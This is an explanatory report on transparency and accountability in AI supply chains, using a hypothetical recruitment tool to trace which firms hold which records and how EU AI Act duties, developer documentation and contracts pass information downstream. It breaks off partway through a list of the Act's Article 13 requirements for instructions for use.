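# Transparency in AI supply chains: the evidence that accountability and human oversight need

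## How an AI system is built by many firms, and who must answer for it

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations that contribute data, labour, computing, models, software or services to an AI system. European Union law calls it the value chain. A firm is upstream of another if it is closer to the origin of the inputs, and downstream if it is closer to the final use. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an early period of machine learning in which one organisation, often one researcher, collected the data, chose the model, trained it and tested it. Over the last two decades, that work has been split among organisations. Shared datasets and paid labelling services took over much of the data work, and researchers learned to adapt existing models to new tasks instead of training each one from scratch. General-purpose models, which can be used for many tasks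 and which other firms build products on, came after 2022, and buying in became the usual approach. Hopkins and colleagues regard this as the normal growth of an industry, since specialists work more cheaply. The drawback is that the firm selling the finished product made only part of it.

That complicates accountability, which here means a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another that can judge it and impose consequences. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) adopts this sense and distinguishes it from a looser one, in which "accountable" is praise for anyone who behaves responsibly. A regulator cannot judge conduct if it receives no account of it, or an account that nobody can check. Accountability in the stricter sense therefore depends on transparency, the degree to which people with a given role can get true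 answers to the questions their role requires them to ask (the next section defines this more precisely). Human oversight also depends on transparency, because it means supervision by people who understand a system well enough to question, override or stop it.

### A recruitment tool, link by link

A hypothetical recruitment tool is built on another company's language model. It scores each job application and writes a short summary for a reviewer at the employer, who may overrule the tool. Every link in this supply chain has real counterparts.

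An annotation firm is at the far end of the supply chain. Its workers compare pairs of machine-written answers and mark the better one, and the model learns from their choices. Cobbe and colleagues note that such work often goes to low-paid, insecure workers in the Global South, through companies such as Sama or Amazon's marketplace Mechanical Turk. The annotation firm writes instructions for its workers and can record who judged what and how often two of them disagreed. It delivers the finished labels and keeps the instructions and records, unless its contract says otherwise. Suppose the instructions told workers to prefer summaries that point out gaps in a career. Those instructions would interest an applicant who took three years off to raise a child, but the employer is three contracts away from the firm that holds them.

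The developer, the firm that trains the general-purpose model, decides which text goes into training and which behaviour to reward. It tests the model and later replaces it with newer versions. It keeps lists of the datasets, the training settings, the test results and the version history. No other firm in the supply chain has as much evidence, and the developer can protect much of it as a trade secret, which is valuable confidential information that the law shields from disclosure.

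A cloud host supplies the machines that run the model, and the model usually stays on them. The recruitment software sends the text of an application to the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program calls another, and gets an answer back. The host keeps time-stamped records of these calls for billing and security. Depending on the settings, the host or the developer may also store the text. Cobbe and colleagues stress how much control this arrangement leaves with the supplier, which can change the model, rewrite the terms or withdraw the service after the customer has built a business on it.

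The recruitment software vendor turns the model into a product. It writes the standing instructions that tell the model how to read an application, decides how applications are scored, and may buy other components. Hopkins and colleagues sketch a hiring chain in which a program that turns scanned pages into text feeds a text-extraction tool, which feeds a predictor of candidate quality, which feeds the hiring tool. An error in reading a scan could therefore make a candidate look weak to the employer. The vendor holds its instructions, its own tests and each customer's settings. If it chose to save the information, it also knows which version of the model answered each request.

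The employer provides the job description, perhaps sets a cut-off score, and makes the decision. It keeps the score, the summary and a record of what the reviewer did with them. The applicant submits a CV and receives a letter, and may have no other records of the process.

These records may not all exist. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of the stakeholders in AI supply chains, describes few standards of practice and little robust record-keeping across the chain. This creates a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another. Responsibility can also be diluted within a single organisation, when several teams share it and no one in particular answers for it. *No One to Blame* (2026), which sorts the conditions for unaccountable AI into nine categories, lists this dilution separately from the gaps between organisations.

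### Why the chain is a network with loops

Real supply chains can contain loops, unlike the example above, which runs in a line from annotator to applicant. Applicants use language models to write their CVs, and a developer that later trains its model on such text is training it on the output of models derived from it. Hopkins and colleagues warn that this loop can make writing more uniform. Data can also flow back to suppliers, some of which refine their models on what customers send them. One company may also have several roles in the same chain. Cobbe and colleagues describe a chain in which the same cloud firm hosts one AI service, sells another to a competitor, and runs the servers for the finished application.

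Money in the AI supply chain can also move in a loop. Microsoft invested in the Abu Dhabi company G42, G42 helped to found the investment firm MGX, MGX invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buying a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* and point out that "upstream" and "downstream" lose their clear meaning inside a loop. This matters to anyone seeking evidence, because a firm that vouches for its supplier may also own part of it.

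Their study, from November 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to map the network from public documents. The researchers started with 36 large model developers. For every month since November 2022, they ran Google searches that paired each developer's name with words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing". They then used a language model to process each page twice and extract who supplies, funds, owns or regulates whom. The resulting dataset covers more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. A stricter filter, which drops names that rarely recur, leaves 4,520 organisations and some 37,000 links. When the researchers checked 50 entries by hand, 45 were right on every point, one listed a planned deal instead of a concluded one, and four had sources they could no longer check. Among companies, the best-connected tenth account for about 80% of the recorded ties.

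Those figures describe the publicised part of the industry. They leave out confidential deals and most paywalled pages, and the sources are largely in English. Coverage is dense around the 36 starting firms and thins out with distance, so there is less information about annotation contractors and mid-sized recruitment vendors. About 80% of the links rest on a single document. Documents covering the same deal can disagree. In February 2026, one outlet reported an Nvidia investment in OpenAI of up to $100 billion, while another reported roughly $20 billion. Each entry gives two names, a type of relationship, a date, a one-sentence description and the supporting excerpt. An investigator could use it to learn whom to ask, but it doesn't record which model version scored a given application or what instructions the annotators worked from.

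### How far each firm can see

Firms inside the chain often know little more. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a participant cannot see who contributed what. A firm generally knows its direct partners and perhaps its partners' partners. In the example, the vendor knows the developer and probably the cloud host. The employer knows the vendor and, if it asks, the developer's name. Neither can see the annotation firm.

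Firms can see no better downstream. Suppliers of AI services sell to many customers on standard terms, with few checks on who they are or what they intend, so a developer may not know that its model screens job applicants. This undermines risk assessment, which requires knowing both how a model was made and where it is used. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no single firm knows enough about both. A firm that does not know who may later demand an account from it also does not know which records to keep. The argument is conceptual. The researchers did not measure how many steps along a supply chain real firms can see, and the number surely varies from chain to chain.

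Commercial secrecy only partly explains why organisations don't know about risks in the AI systems they use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons. A supplier may know of a risk but not disclose it, most likely to protect confidentiality. It may not have noticed that it created one. Or the risk may come from the way several firms' components interact, and appear only once the system is in use. A duty to disclose can overcome secrecy but cannot reveal a risk that no one has noticed, so someone also has to test the assembled system.

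Information can also become less accurate as it passes from firm to firm, and Hopkins and colleagues tested this on a hiring tool of the kind described above. Suppose the law requires the last firm in the chain to explain each score. The explanation they studied lists how much the score would change if each fact about the applicant changed slightly. The last firm cannot freely probe its suppliers' models, so it combines their explanations with its own using the chain rule of calculus. Each explanation is an estimate with some error, and the researchers proved that the expected squared error at the end of a chain of *d* firms can grow with a factor of the form *C*^(*d*−1), where *C* is a constant that depends on the models and on how noisy each estimate is. When *C* is larger than one, this factor grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

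They then simulated chains of different lengths and widths, using small neural networks and artificial data. The longer or wider the chain, the less the passed-along explanation resembled the one that a firm with access to every component would have produced. Someone who followed the passed-along explanation would also have had to change more about themselves than necessary to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Small networks differ greatly from language models, and the simulations covered only one mathematical type of explanation, so the size of the effect in a real recruitment tool is unknown. But the effect occurs because no firm can look inside its supplier's model, which is also true of the real tool.

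### Whose job it is

Greater transparency would not settle who should act on what it reveals. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI in start-ups, multinationals, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged that systems like theirs could do harm, but they regularly saw dealing with it as the job of someone else, nearly always elsewhere in the chain. Widder and Nafus call this a dislocated sense of accountability.

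People at each level of the chain, even the bottom, placed responsibility elsewhere, and where they placed it depended on their own position. One engineer high in the chain, where the products are general methods and tools, compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose customer makes gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer in the middle had assembled translation demos from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, which others had written, and expected the client who deployed the service to deal with any bias. Lower down, a technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for defence clients could see the customers quite well, and was glad that programme managers stood between them and his engineers.

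Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that nobody needs to know how anyone else's part works. Modularity is good engineering, but people who work this way learn to treat anything outside their own part as out of scope. Companies can do the same. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder recalls that OpenAI disavowed accountability for the pay and conditions of the workers who filtered traumatic content for ChatGPT, on the grounds that a subcontractor employed them.

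Twenty-seven interviews cannot show how common the attitude is, and some of them describe exceptions. One company cancelled a contract after press reports about what its customer was doing with the software. Another company's client ordered what it called "object tracking". A developer who looked through the training videos saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night, and realised that the system would flag them when they rested. Her team put off work on the project until the client gave up. Her decision to look at the data changed the outcome, and she may have been the only person who had looked. By contrast, a student building cancer-detection software did not know how the X-ray machines that produced the images worked. Widder and Nafus doubt that better documentation of the dataset would have helped, since the student was not equipped to interpret it.

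### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, assigns responsibilities by role. A provider places a system or model on the market, or puts it into service, under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. In the example, the developer is the provider of the general-purpose model, the vendor is the provider of the recruitment tool, and the employer is the deployer. An employer that built the same tool for itself would be both provider and deployer. The annotation firm and the cloud host are neither, as long as they only supply labels and machines, and what they must tell the others depends largely on their contracts. Article 2 covers providers that put systems or models on the EU market, whether they are based inside or outside the Union, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act, *AI Act Redline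 Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The EU AI Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use of AI, which brings the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. Cobbe and colleagues, writing about the draft Act, feared that such duties would fall on firms far downstream, which cannot control how a model was trained, while the firm that trained it would have none. The final Act partly addresses this concern by placing separate duties on providers of general-purpose models.

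Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. High-risk duties for recruitment tools were due to begin on that second date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in member states' preparations. High-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

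A tool on the market before its compliance date must meet these duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amended article does not specify whether replacing a language model with its successor counts as a significant change. Until December 2027, the developer is the only firm in the example with documentation duties in force under the Act.

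## What information must show before it counts as evidence

In the AI Act, transparency also covers notices, which are much simpler than documentation. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) define its scope. Providers must design their systems so that people learn when they are interacting directly with AI, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. According to the Commission's summary, deployers must tell people about deepfakes, emotion recognition and certain texts on matters of public interest.

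The recruitment tool may not need a notice. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, counts a system as interactive only if it communicates directly with people and its provider intends it to. A tool that reads uploaded CVs and reports to a reviewer probably doesn't meet this test, but one that interviews applicants by chat does. Even then, the law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the duty to give notice doesn't apply where the AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

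An applicant can learn from an AI-identity notice that a machine is involved, but not what the machine looked for. A vendor can display the same notice whether or not its tool discriminates. To count as evidence, information must make an informed person more or less confident of a particular answer. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which matches the Act's requirements to ways of checking them, groups these notices with traceability and dataset documentation but checks them separately. That is sensible, since a firm can pass the check on notices without keeping usable records.

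### Answerability

What counts as an answer depends on who is asking and why. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) define a system as transparent to a role to the degree that people in that role can settle their legitimate questions from the part of the system they can reach. A question is legitimate if someone needs the answer to exercise a right or meet a duty that comes with the role. For example, a recruiter who must treat candidates equally can legitimately ask whether the recruitment tool does so.

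The researchers take the exact meaning of "settle" from inquisitive semantics, a branch of logic that represents a question by the pieces of information that would resolve it. They draw the decision process as a network of places where information sits, joined by steps that transform it. A question divides the possible networks into alternatives; "Did a person score this candidate?" has two. Let *K* be the set of networks compatible with everything the holder of a role knows. The holder has settled the question when *K* lies entirely inside one alternative, and has partly settled it when *K* excludes some alternatives but leaves several open. Some questions have no answer because they assume something false. For example, if a tool scores every answer separately, no record can show an applicant how it weighed her third answer against her first.

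Two kinds of access matter: knowledge of how the process works, from documentation or training, and information about what happened in actual cases, from logs or a live interface. Brännström and colleagues compare the first to a manual in a drawer and the second to a wall of gauges, because the manual is needed to read the gauges but can't replace them.

They deliberately leave out whether the person would understand the answer. They argue that a true answer has to exist before anyone can explain it well, and that a pleasing explanation is misleading if it doesn't match the actual process. This order of work is fair, but it leaves a large part of the problem for later.

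### A recruitment tool at a municipality

The researchers applied the definition to a commercial recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. They drew on more than ten hours of interviews with recruiters, managers, technical staff and the vendor, and on documents from both organisations. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and gives the municipality a ranked list.

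Structural answerability concerns which questions the design alone can settle. For example, the design shows that the tool does not use the CV in scoring, because the vendor deliberately excluded CVs and the network has no path from CV to score. But it could not settle whether scoring was automatic, because it left four possibilities open. Three were automatic, and in the fourth, which applied to a minority of candidates, outside human evaluators did the scoring. Only a record of the particular case could show whether a candidate was scored automatically or by a person, and the output that reached the recruiter did not include this information.

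Answerability across organisations came up because the tool would sit inside the municipality's own hiring process. Brännström and colleagues modelled three ways of fitting it in:

- With minimal integration, the tool takes applications and removes people who lack a mandatory requirement. Recruiters and managers assess everyone else.
- With assessment integration, the tool's ranking replaces the scores that the recruiter and the hiring manager used to give independently. They come to the selection meeting without opinions of their own, and accepting the ranking takes less effort than overriding it.
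- With full integration, there is no selection meeting. Candidates below a cut-off are out, and no person has looked at them.

The software is identical in all three. An applicant who asks whether a human considered her application can't get the answer from either the vendor's documentation or the municipality's hiring guidelines alone.

Role-dependent answerability adds the question of who can see what. Suppose a rejected candidate appeals. The official who hears the appeal can read every answer with its score. Two hostile answers understandably got zero, but sixteen competent answers also got uniformly low scores, so the official can tell that something is off. The official can't see whether a model or a person gave those scores, or how. The candidate remembers the interview well and probably imagines a single AI assessor that followed the conversation, but one part of the system gathered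 the answers and other parts scored each of them separately. The human evaluators did take earlier answers into account, so the same score could mean different things for different people. An Article 50 notice would hardly have helped, since telling the candidate that she is talking to an AI gives her even less reason to suspect a human scorer.

Brännström and colleagues then judged how fully 24 questions from five roles could be answered under each arrangement. A recruiter could fully answer "Does this candidate meet the criteria?" before the tool arrived and under minimal integration. With assessment integration the question was only partly answerable, and with full integration it could not be answered for anyone below the cut-off. But assessment integration also let the HR manager partly reconstruct from records how a decision had been made, presumably because the tool writes its scores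 down. This had not been possible before the tool arrived, because selection meetings left only personal notes and rough scores.

Undisclosed human scorers and unlogged meetings were the two recurring gaps. After the assessment, the municipality introduced new logging routines for informal decisions, and the vendor had to disclose which candidates human evaluators had scored. Each fix helped people in several roles, which is the best argument for starting from questions instead of a list of documents.

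This is still one case, and the verdicts are the researchers' interpretation of a model of the process, made before the municipality had integrated the tool. Nobody has tested whether a real appeal would go better. Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that was paid for the assessment, though not for the research. The method also can't determine which questions are legitimate. Someone has to argue that from the law or the duties of the job, and the researchers found that many organisations struggle to say what they owe to whom.

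### Who needs which record

The table below shows roughly what the same exercise gives for the running example. The questions are examples, and the holder listed is the firm most likely to have the record, if anyone kept it.

| Role | Question | Record that would settle it | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Did the summary leave out anything in this application that matters for the job? | The full application beside the summary, with the criteria the tool applied | Employer; vendor for the criteria |
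| Employer | With our settings, does the tool score people with career gaps lower than equally qualified others? | Test results for that version and those settings, using matched applications | Vendor; employer for its own past scores |
| Vendor | Did the language model change between March and April? | The model's version history, and a version identifier for each answer | Developer; perhaps the cloud host |
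| Regulator | Did the vendor know of a bias before it sold the tool? | Dated test reports, and the internal decisions that followed them | Vendor; developer for tests of the model |
| Court | Would this applicant have got through without the three-year gap? | The stored application, instructions, settings and model version, and reruns with the gap removed | Employer, vendor and developer together |
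| Applicant | What did the employer measure me against, and did a person decide? | The criteria, the cut-off score, and a log of what the reviewer opened and did | Employer; vendor for the criteria |

The court's question is probably the hardest to answer, because a rerun is possible only if the developer still has the old model. Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so the court would need many reruns, with and without the gap, to see a difference.

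Applicants don't have to read every record themselves. Brännström and colleagues allow for questions that a person in one role can answer only through someone in another, as when a candidate relies on an appeals official. This works if the official has the access that the candidate lacks. In the municipal case, the official had only some of that access.

### Tests for a record

A record has to bear on the question being asked, and the records that disclosure rules require often don't. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked out the least disclosure that would serve each of the usual reasons for disclosing training data. Someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on her personal data needs a lookup that returns yes or no for a given document, but current policies require only general descriptions. A representative dataset is neither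 necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, since a developer can correct for skewed data during training, so an employer worried about biased scores should ask for tests of the scores.

The record must also cover the exact version of the system that made the decision. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) observe in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* that developers revise their leading models without announcing a schedule, and that the firms building on those models understand the effects poorly. A bias test from January is weak evidence about a score from June if the model, the vendor's instructions or the employer's cut-off changed in between. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers that sign it to keep their documentation current and to save old versions of it for ten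 years after the model goes on the market. Those old versions would help a court if the vendor had also recorded which version of the model it was using.

Completeness is harder to judge, because the reader can't see what is missing. Brännström and colleagues prove a small result that shows why one gap can make the visible information inconclusive. If six visible sub-scores seem to feed an applicant's total, but a hidden adjustment feeds it too, the adjustment might override all six, so an outsider can't conclude that any of them affected the outcome. Shen and colleagues distinguish two errors in a list of training data: it can include data that the developer never used, or omit data that it did use. Omissions are very hard to find unless the examiner already suspects that particular data was used.

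How soon people need the record depends on their role. A reviewer needs it before the employer sends the letter. A court can wait much longer, provided someone has kept the record. The code of practice gives developers 14 days to answer a downstream firm's request for up-to-date information, which is reasonable for a vendor choosing a model but too slow for a reviewer whose shortlist is due the same day.

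Someone other than the author must be able to check the record. Advocates of AI disclosure often point to nutrition labels, so Shen and colleagues looked at how well those work in the United States. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both the FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless stopped checking labels by random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Some claims about AI are even harder to check from outside. Querying a model won't reveal what its annotators earned, so a regulator may have to wait for an annotator to complain. For certain other claims, technical proofs can replace trust in the author, as a later section explains.

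Finally, a person who reads the record has to be able to act on it. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) describes workshops in which people who examined search rankings wanted to correct and contest the results as well as understand them. It warns that transparency without such recourse can create an illusion of accountability. Percy and d'Avila Garcez imagine a therapist who supervises several chatbots at once, must step in when one of them produces a flagged output, and takes the blame if things go wrong. This therapist has information and liability but very little control. A reviewer may be in the same position if the employer formally allows overrides but expects a hundred decisions a day. A later section covers experiments on what reviewers do with better information.

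### How much a record should change anyone's mind

Records that pass these tests can still differ greatly in strength. Bayes' theorem gives a way to express the difference. For the claim that a firm complied with some duty,

*odds after seeing the record = odds before × P(record if compliant) / P(record if non-compliant)*

A record's likelihood ratio is the probability that a compliant firm would produce it, divided by the probability that a non-compliant firm would. The ratio is large when compliant firms usually have the record and non-compliant firms usually can't produce it. If both kinds of firm produce it equally often, the ratio is one and the record is not evidence of compliance, even if every word in it is true.

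The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a vendor did or didn't test its tool properly for bias, and the vendor produces a signed statement of its commitment to fair hiring. If 95% of compliant firms and 90% of non-compliant firms issue such statements, compliant firms are about 1.06 times as likely to issue one, and the investigator's confidence that the vendor tested properly should rise from 50% to about 51%. Suppose the vendor had instead produced dated test results for the version on sale, with the raw scores. If 90% of compliant firms but only 15% of non-compliant firms could do that, compliant firms would be 6 times as likely to produce such results, and the investigator's confidence should rise from 50% to about 86%.

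A missing record is informative too. With the same numbers, if the vendor can't produce the test results, the investigator's confidence should fall from 50% to about 11%. The effect of the results also depends on the investigator's initial confidence. If the vendor has a bad history and the investigator starts at 10%, the test results raise confidence only to 40%.

The test results are stronger evidence than the statement mostly because only 15% of non-compliant firms have convincing results to show, and that figure depends on whether anyone checks. Test results are easy to fake when nobody does. If 60% of non-compliant firms had convincing results, the ratio would drop to 1.5, and the investigator who started at 50% would end at 60%. Outside checks therefore make even unchecked records more reliable, because they discourage forgery.

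The ratios for different records can be multiplied only if the records are independent of each other, given whether the firm complied. If an auditor ran separate tests that also had a ratio of 6, the combined ratio would be 36, raising confidence from 50% to about 97%. A letter in which the auditor merely repeats the vendor's figures adds almost nothing. In a supply chain, one developer's claim may be repeated in the vendor's brochure and the employer's risk assessment, and so look like three sources.

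### Ananny and Crawford's objections

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) make the best-known case for doubting that getting information out of firms is worth the effort, an assumption behind the argument so far. They dispute that seeing a system amounts to knowing how it works and being able to govern it, and they list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal.

Several limitations of transparency concern the people who disclose information and those who receive it. Transparency leaves individuals to find and interpret the information themselves. Exposure does little to change a firm powerful enough to withstand it, as the data-broker industry has so far. Professions guard their expertise, which limits what outsiders see. There is also little solid research showing that openness produces trust. Disclosure can endanger vulnerable people, and a firm can hide damaging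 information by releasing it among thousands of harmless pages. Discussions of transparency also tend to treat total secrecy and total openness as the only options.

Ananny and Crawford also point out that engineers with full access to faulty image-recognition software could not say exactly where its errors arose. They argue that people understand a complex system better by interacting with it than by looking inside it. Systems also change, so even the code and all the training data would show only how a system worked at one moment. They recommend examining how a system's people, organisations and software work together, instead of looking inside any one component. The municipal case supports this recommendation, because applicants went through three very different hiring processes that used the same software.

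Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) reply in *Reclaiming transparency* that the critics blame transparency for failing to do what was never its job. Disclosure supplies information that courts, parliaments, regulators and journalists must then question, and some of them can impose consequences. On their view, if a disclosure has no effect, those bodies have failed and should be strengthened. Busuioc and colleagues also argue that disclosure can be useful even when ordinary people can't follow it, because experts can follow it and raise the alarm on their behalf. That is much harder if the experts must first reverse-engineer a secret model.

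Busuioc and colleagues also worry that once people dismiss disclosure, firms offer explanations instead and choose what to explain, with no outside check on accuracy. They see a precedent in the European Central Bank, which argued that transparency meant structuring information so that the public could understand it, and in their view used this argument to keep control over what it revealed. They also cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where information was lacking rather than excessive. An algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and when victims challenged it, they learned that officials could not access its inputs.

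Both sides accept that transparency alone doesn't produce accountability. They disagree about whether access to the inside of a system is worth fighting for. For a supply chain it seems to be, because examining the whole chain requires records from the firms in it. Several of the objections then become requirements for those records. If systems change, firms should keep each version. Reviewers should start from a question and ask for the page that answers it if a firm can bury the important page.

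The objection about audiences is harder to answer. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. Research on algorithm registers, which are public lists of the algorithms that government bodies use, supports this. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), a German study, reports that earlier research has repeatedly found that registers do more to make officials reflect on their own systems than to enable outside scrutiny. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) attributes this weakness partly to designers who don't clearly know who the readers are or what they need to know. Stating at the outset which role the information is for, and what question people in that role need to answer, addresses that part of the problem, but a regulator still needs staff who can read a test report.

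Record-keeping can also change the conduct it is supposed to capture. *Transparency is Surveillance* starts from Onora O'Neill's argument that people who must publish their reasons will invent presentable ones. Nguyen thinks something worse can happen with honest experts, who may limit themselves to reasons that outsiders can follow and so lose the benefit of their expertise. A recruiter might stop acting on a good feeling about an unusual CV if the form has no place to record it. In hiring this has some benefit, since such feelings can also let discrimination in. Because reviewers may tailor their reasons to the record, a well-phrased reason for an override is fairly weak evidence of why the reviewer made it. An automatic software record of whether the reviewer opened the full application first is harder to fake.

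## How information passes from supplier to supplier

An employer learns most of what it can about a recruitment tool from documents that each firm in the supply chain writes for the next. Under the AI Act, the developer documents its model for the vendor, and the vendor makes written agreements with its suppliers and writes instructions for the employer. Each firm can pass on only what it received or found out for itself, so information missing near the top of the chain tends to be missing further down.

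### From the developer to the vendor

Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer of an AI model to provide documentation to any firm that intends to build the model into an AI system. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, the documentation must give the firm a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable it to meet its own duties under the Act. The developer may still protect its trade secrets. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the Act classes their models as posing systemic risk.

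The European Commission's text of *Annex XII* lists the minimum information the developer must provide. It covers the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can be built into, the acceptable use policy, the licence, and the date and methods of release. The developer must also describe the architecture, the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, any relevant software versions, and how the model works with outside hardware and software. The list also includes the technical means of integrating the model, and the type, origin and curation of the data. An engineer could use this information to connect the model to a recruitment tool, but without test results, which the list does not include, she could not tell how well the model judges applicants.

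Developers that sign the EU's code of practice can use a standard template, the *Model Documentation Form*. The form marks each entry as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream firms. Developers give downstream firms their entries without being asked, but give regulators theirs only after a formal request from the AI Office. The table compares the two.

| Subject | What the vendor receives | What only regulators can request |
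|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names of the model and the versions covered, release dates, any earlier model it was adapted from | Evidence that the model is authentic |
| Design | Architecture, in about 20 words; size, within one of eight bands | Design specifications, with reasons; exact size (AI Office only) |
| Use | Intended or prohibited uses, suitable systems, integration requirements | Nothing significant beyond this |
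| Training process | Nothing | Main stages, what the developer optimised the model for, reasons for key choices |
| Data | Type, broad categories of source, general description of how the developer processed it | How the developer obtained, selected and annotated it; scope and quantity; measures against unsuitable sources and bias |

The annotation firm in the running example told its workers to prefer summaries that point out career gaps. The vendor would not learn of this instruction from the form, because annotation methods are in the right-hand column. A regulator might not either, since the entry has a recommended length of 300 words and also covers how the developer obtained all its data. The form has no entry for evaluation results or known limitations, although under Article 53 the vendor is meant to understand the model's limitations.

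The vendor therefore has to ask for more information. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to answer requests for additional information that a downstream firm needs to understand the model and comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. Trade secrets limit this duty too, but it is probably still more useful to the vendor than the form, provided the vendor knows what to ask.

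The code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Meta isn't on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that haven't signed must still comply with Article 53 and show the Commission some other adequate way of doing so.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) shows how much more a vendor needs. Working with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, Punzi and colleagues broke the Act's main technical requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for a firm that builds a recruitment system on someone else's model. One question is whether the firm can see the whole computation behind a score, including the parts that third-party components perform. The documentation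 for downstream firms contains only part of what developers must prepare for regulators, and Punzi and colleagues conclude that the code leaves this gap largely open. Six of the fifteen authors work at the bank, which would receive such documentation, and nobody has yet tested the questions in a user study.

Even with a closed model, the vendor can run some tests itself. Punzi and colleagues suggest removing particular details from CVs to see how the score changes, and submitting varied applicant profiles to look for bias. In the running example, such tests could reveal a penalty for career gaps without anyone seeing the annotators' instructions. The vendor still wouldn't know where the penalty came from, or whether the next version of the model would have it.

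### What the contracts must add

Article 25(4) is meant to fill such gaps. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. In the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, which includes the 2026 amendments, the agreement must specify, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

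Under the article, the parties must work out for themselves what is necessary. A vendor and a developer could sign an agreement that repeats the Annex XII list and find out only in a dispute whether that was enough. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, but it had not done so when Punzi and colleagues wrote their paper.

Article 25(2) deals with a different situation, in which a firm takes over someone else's finished system. A firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one that is already on the market, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that is high-risk. The original provider then ceases to be the provider of that particular system, but must help its successor. The Act used to describe this help only in general terms. Since the 2026 amendment, it must include, where relevant:

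- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with a high-risk provider's duties
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The item on failure modes is an improvement because it covers what the documentation form leaves out. But a provider that never tested its system on job applications may have nothing to report. In that case, technical access is more useful because the new provider can run the missing tests.

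None of this applies if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. In the running example, how much this exception matters depends on what the developer sells. If it sells access to a model, the vendor builds a new system and is its provider from the start, rather than taking over an existing one. On a literal reading, Article 25(2) then doesn't apply, whatever the developer's terms of use contain, and the vendor must rely on Articles 53 and 25(4) instead. That reading is open to dispute, as Punzi and colleagues also cite Article 25(2) when they discuss what developers should tell customers about models.

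If the developer sells a finished general-purpose assistant and the vendor adapts it to rank applicants, the vendor has changed the assistant's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The developer would normally owe the vendor all three kinds of help, but it owes none if its terms of use rule out high-risk uses. The vendor may then be in breach of contract, and it still has all of a provider's duties, but less information with which to meet them. An employer that used the assistant to screen CVs on its own initiative would be in the same position. The article does not cover a developer that forbids high-risk uses in its terms while knowingly earning money from them.

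If an employer puts its own name on a vendor's recruitment tool, the employer becomes the provider unless its contract with the vendor allocates the duties differently. The vendor could hardly use the exception for vendors that rule out high-risk use, because it sold the tool for recruitment.

### From the vendor to the employer

The last document in the chain is the instructions for use, which must accompany every high-risk system. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires them to be concise, complete, correct and clear, and to include at least:

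- the provider's identity and contact details, and those of any authorised representative
- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that testing has established, and any circumstances that could affect them
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which use or misuse could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where applicable, what the system can do to explain its output, and how to interpret that output
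- when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people, and information about input data and the data used for training and testing
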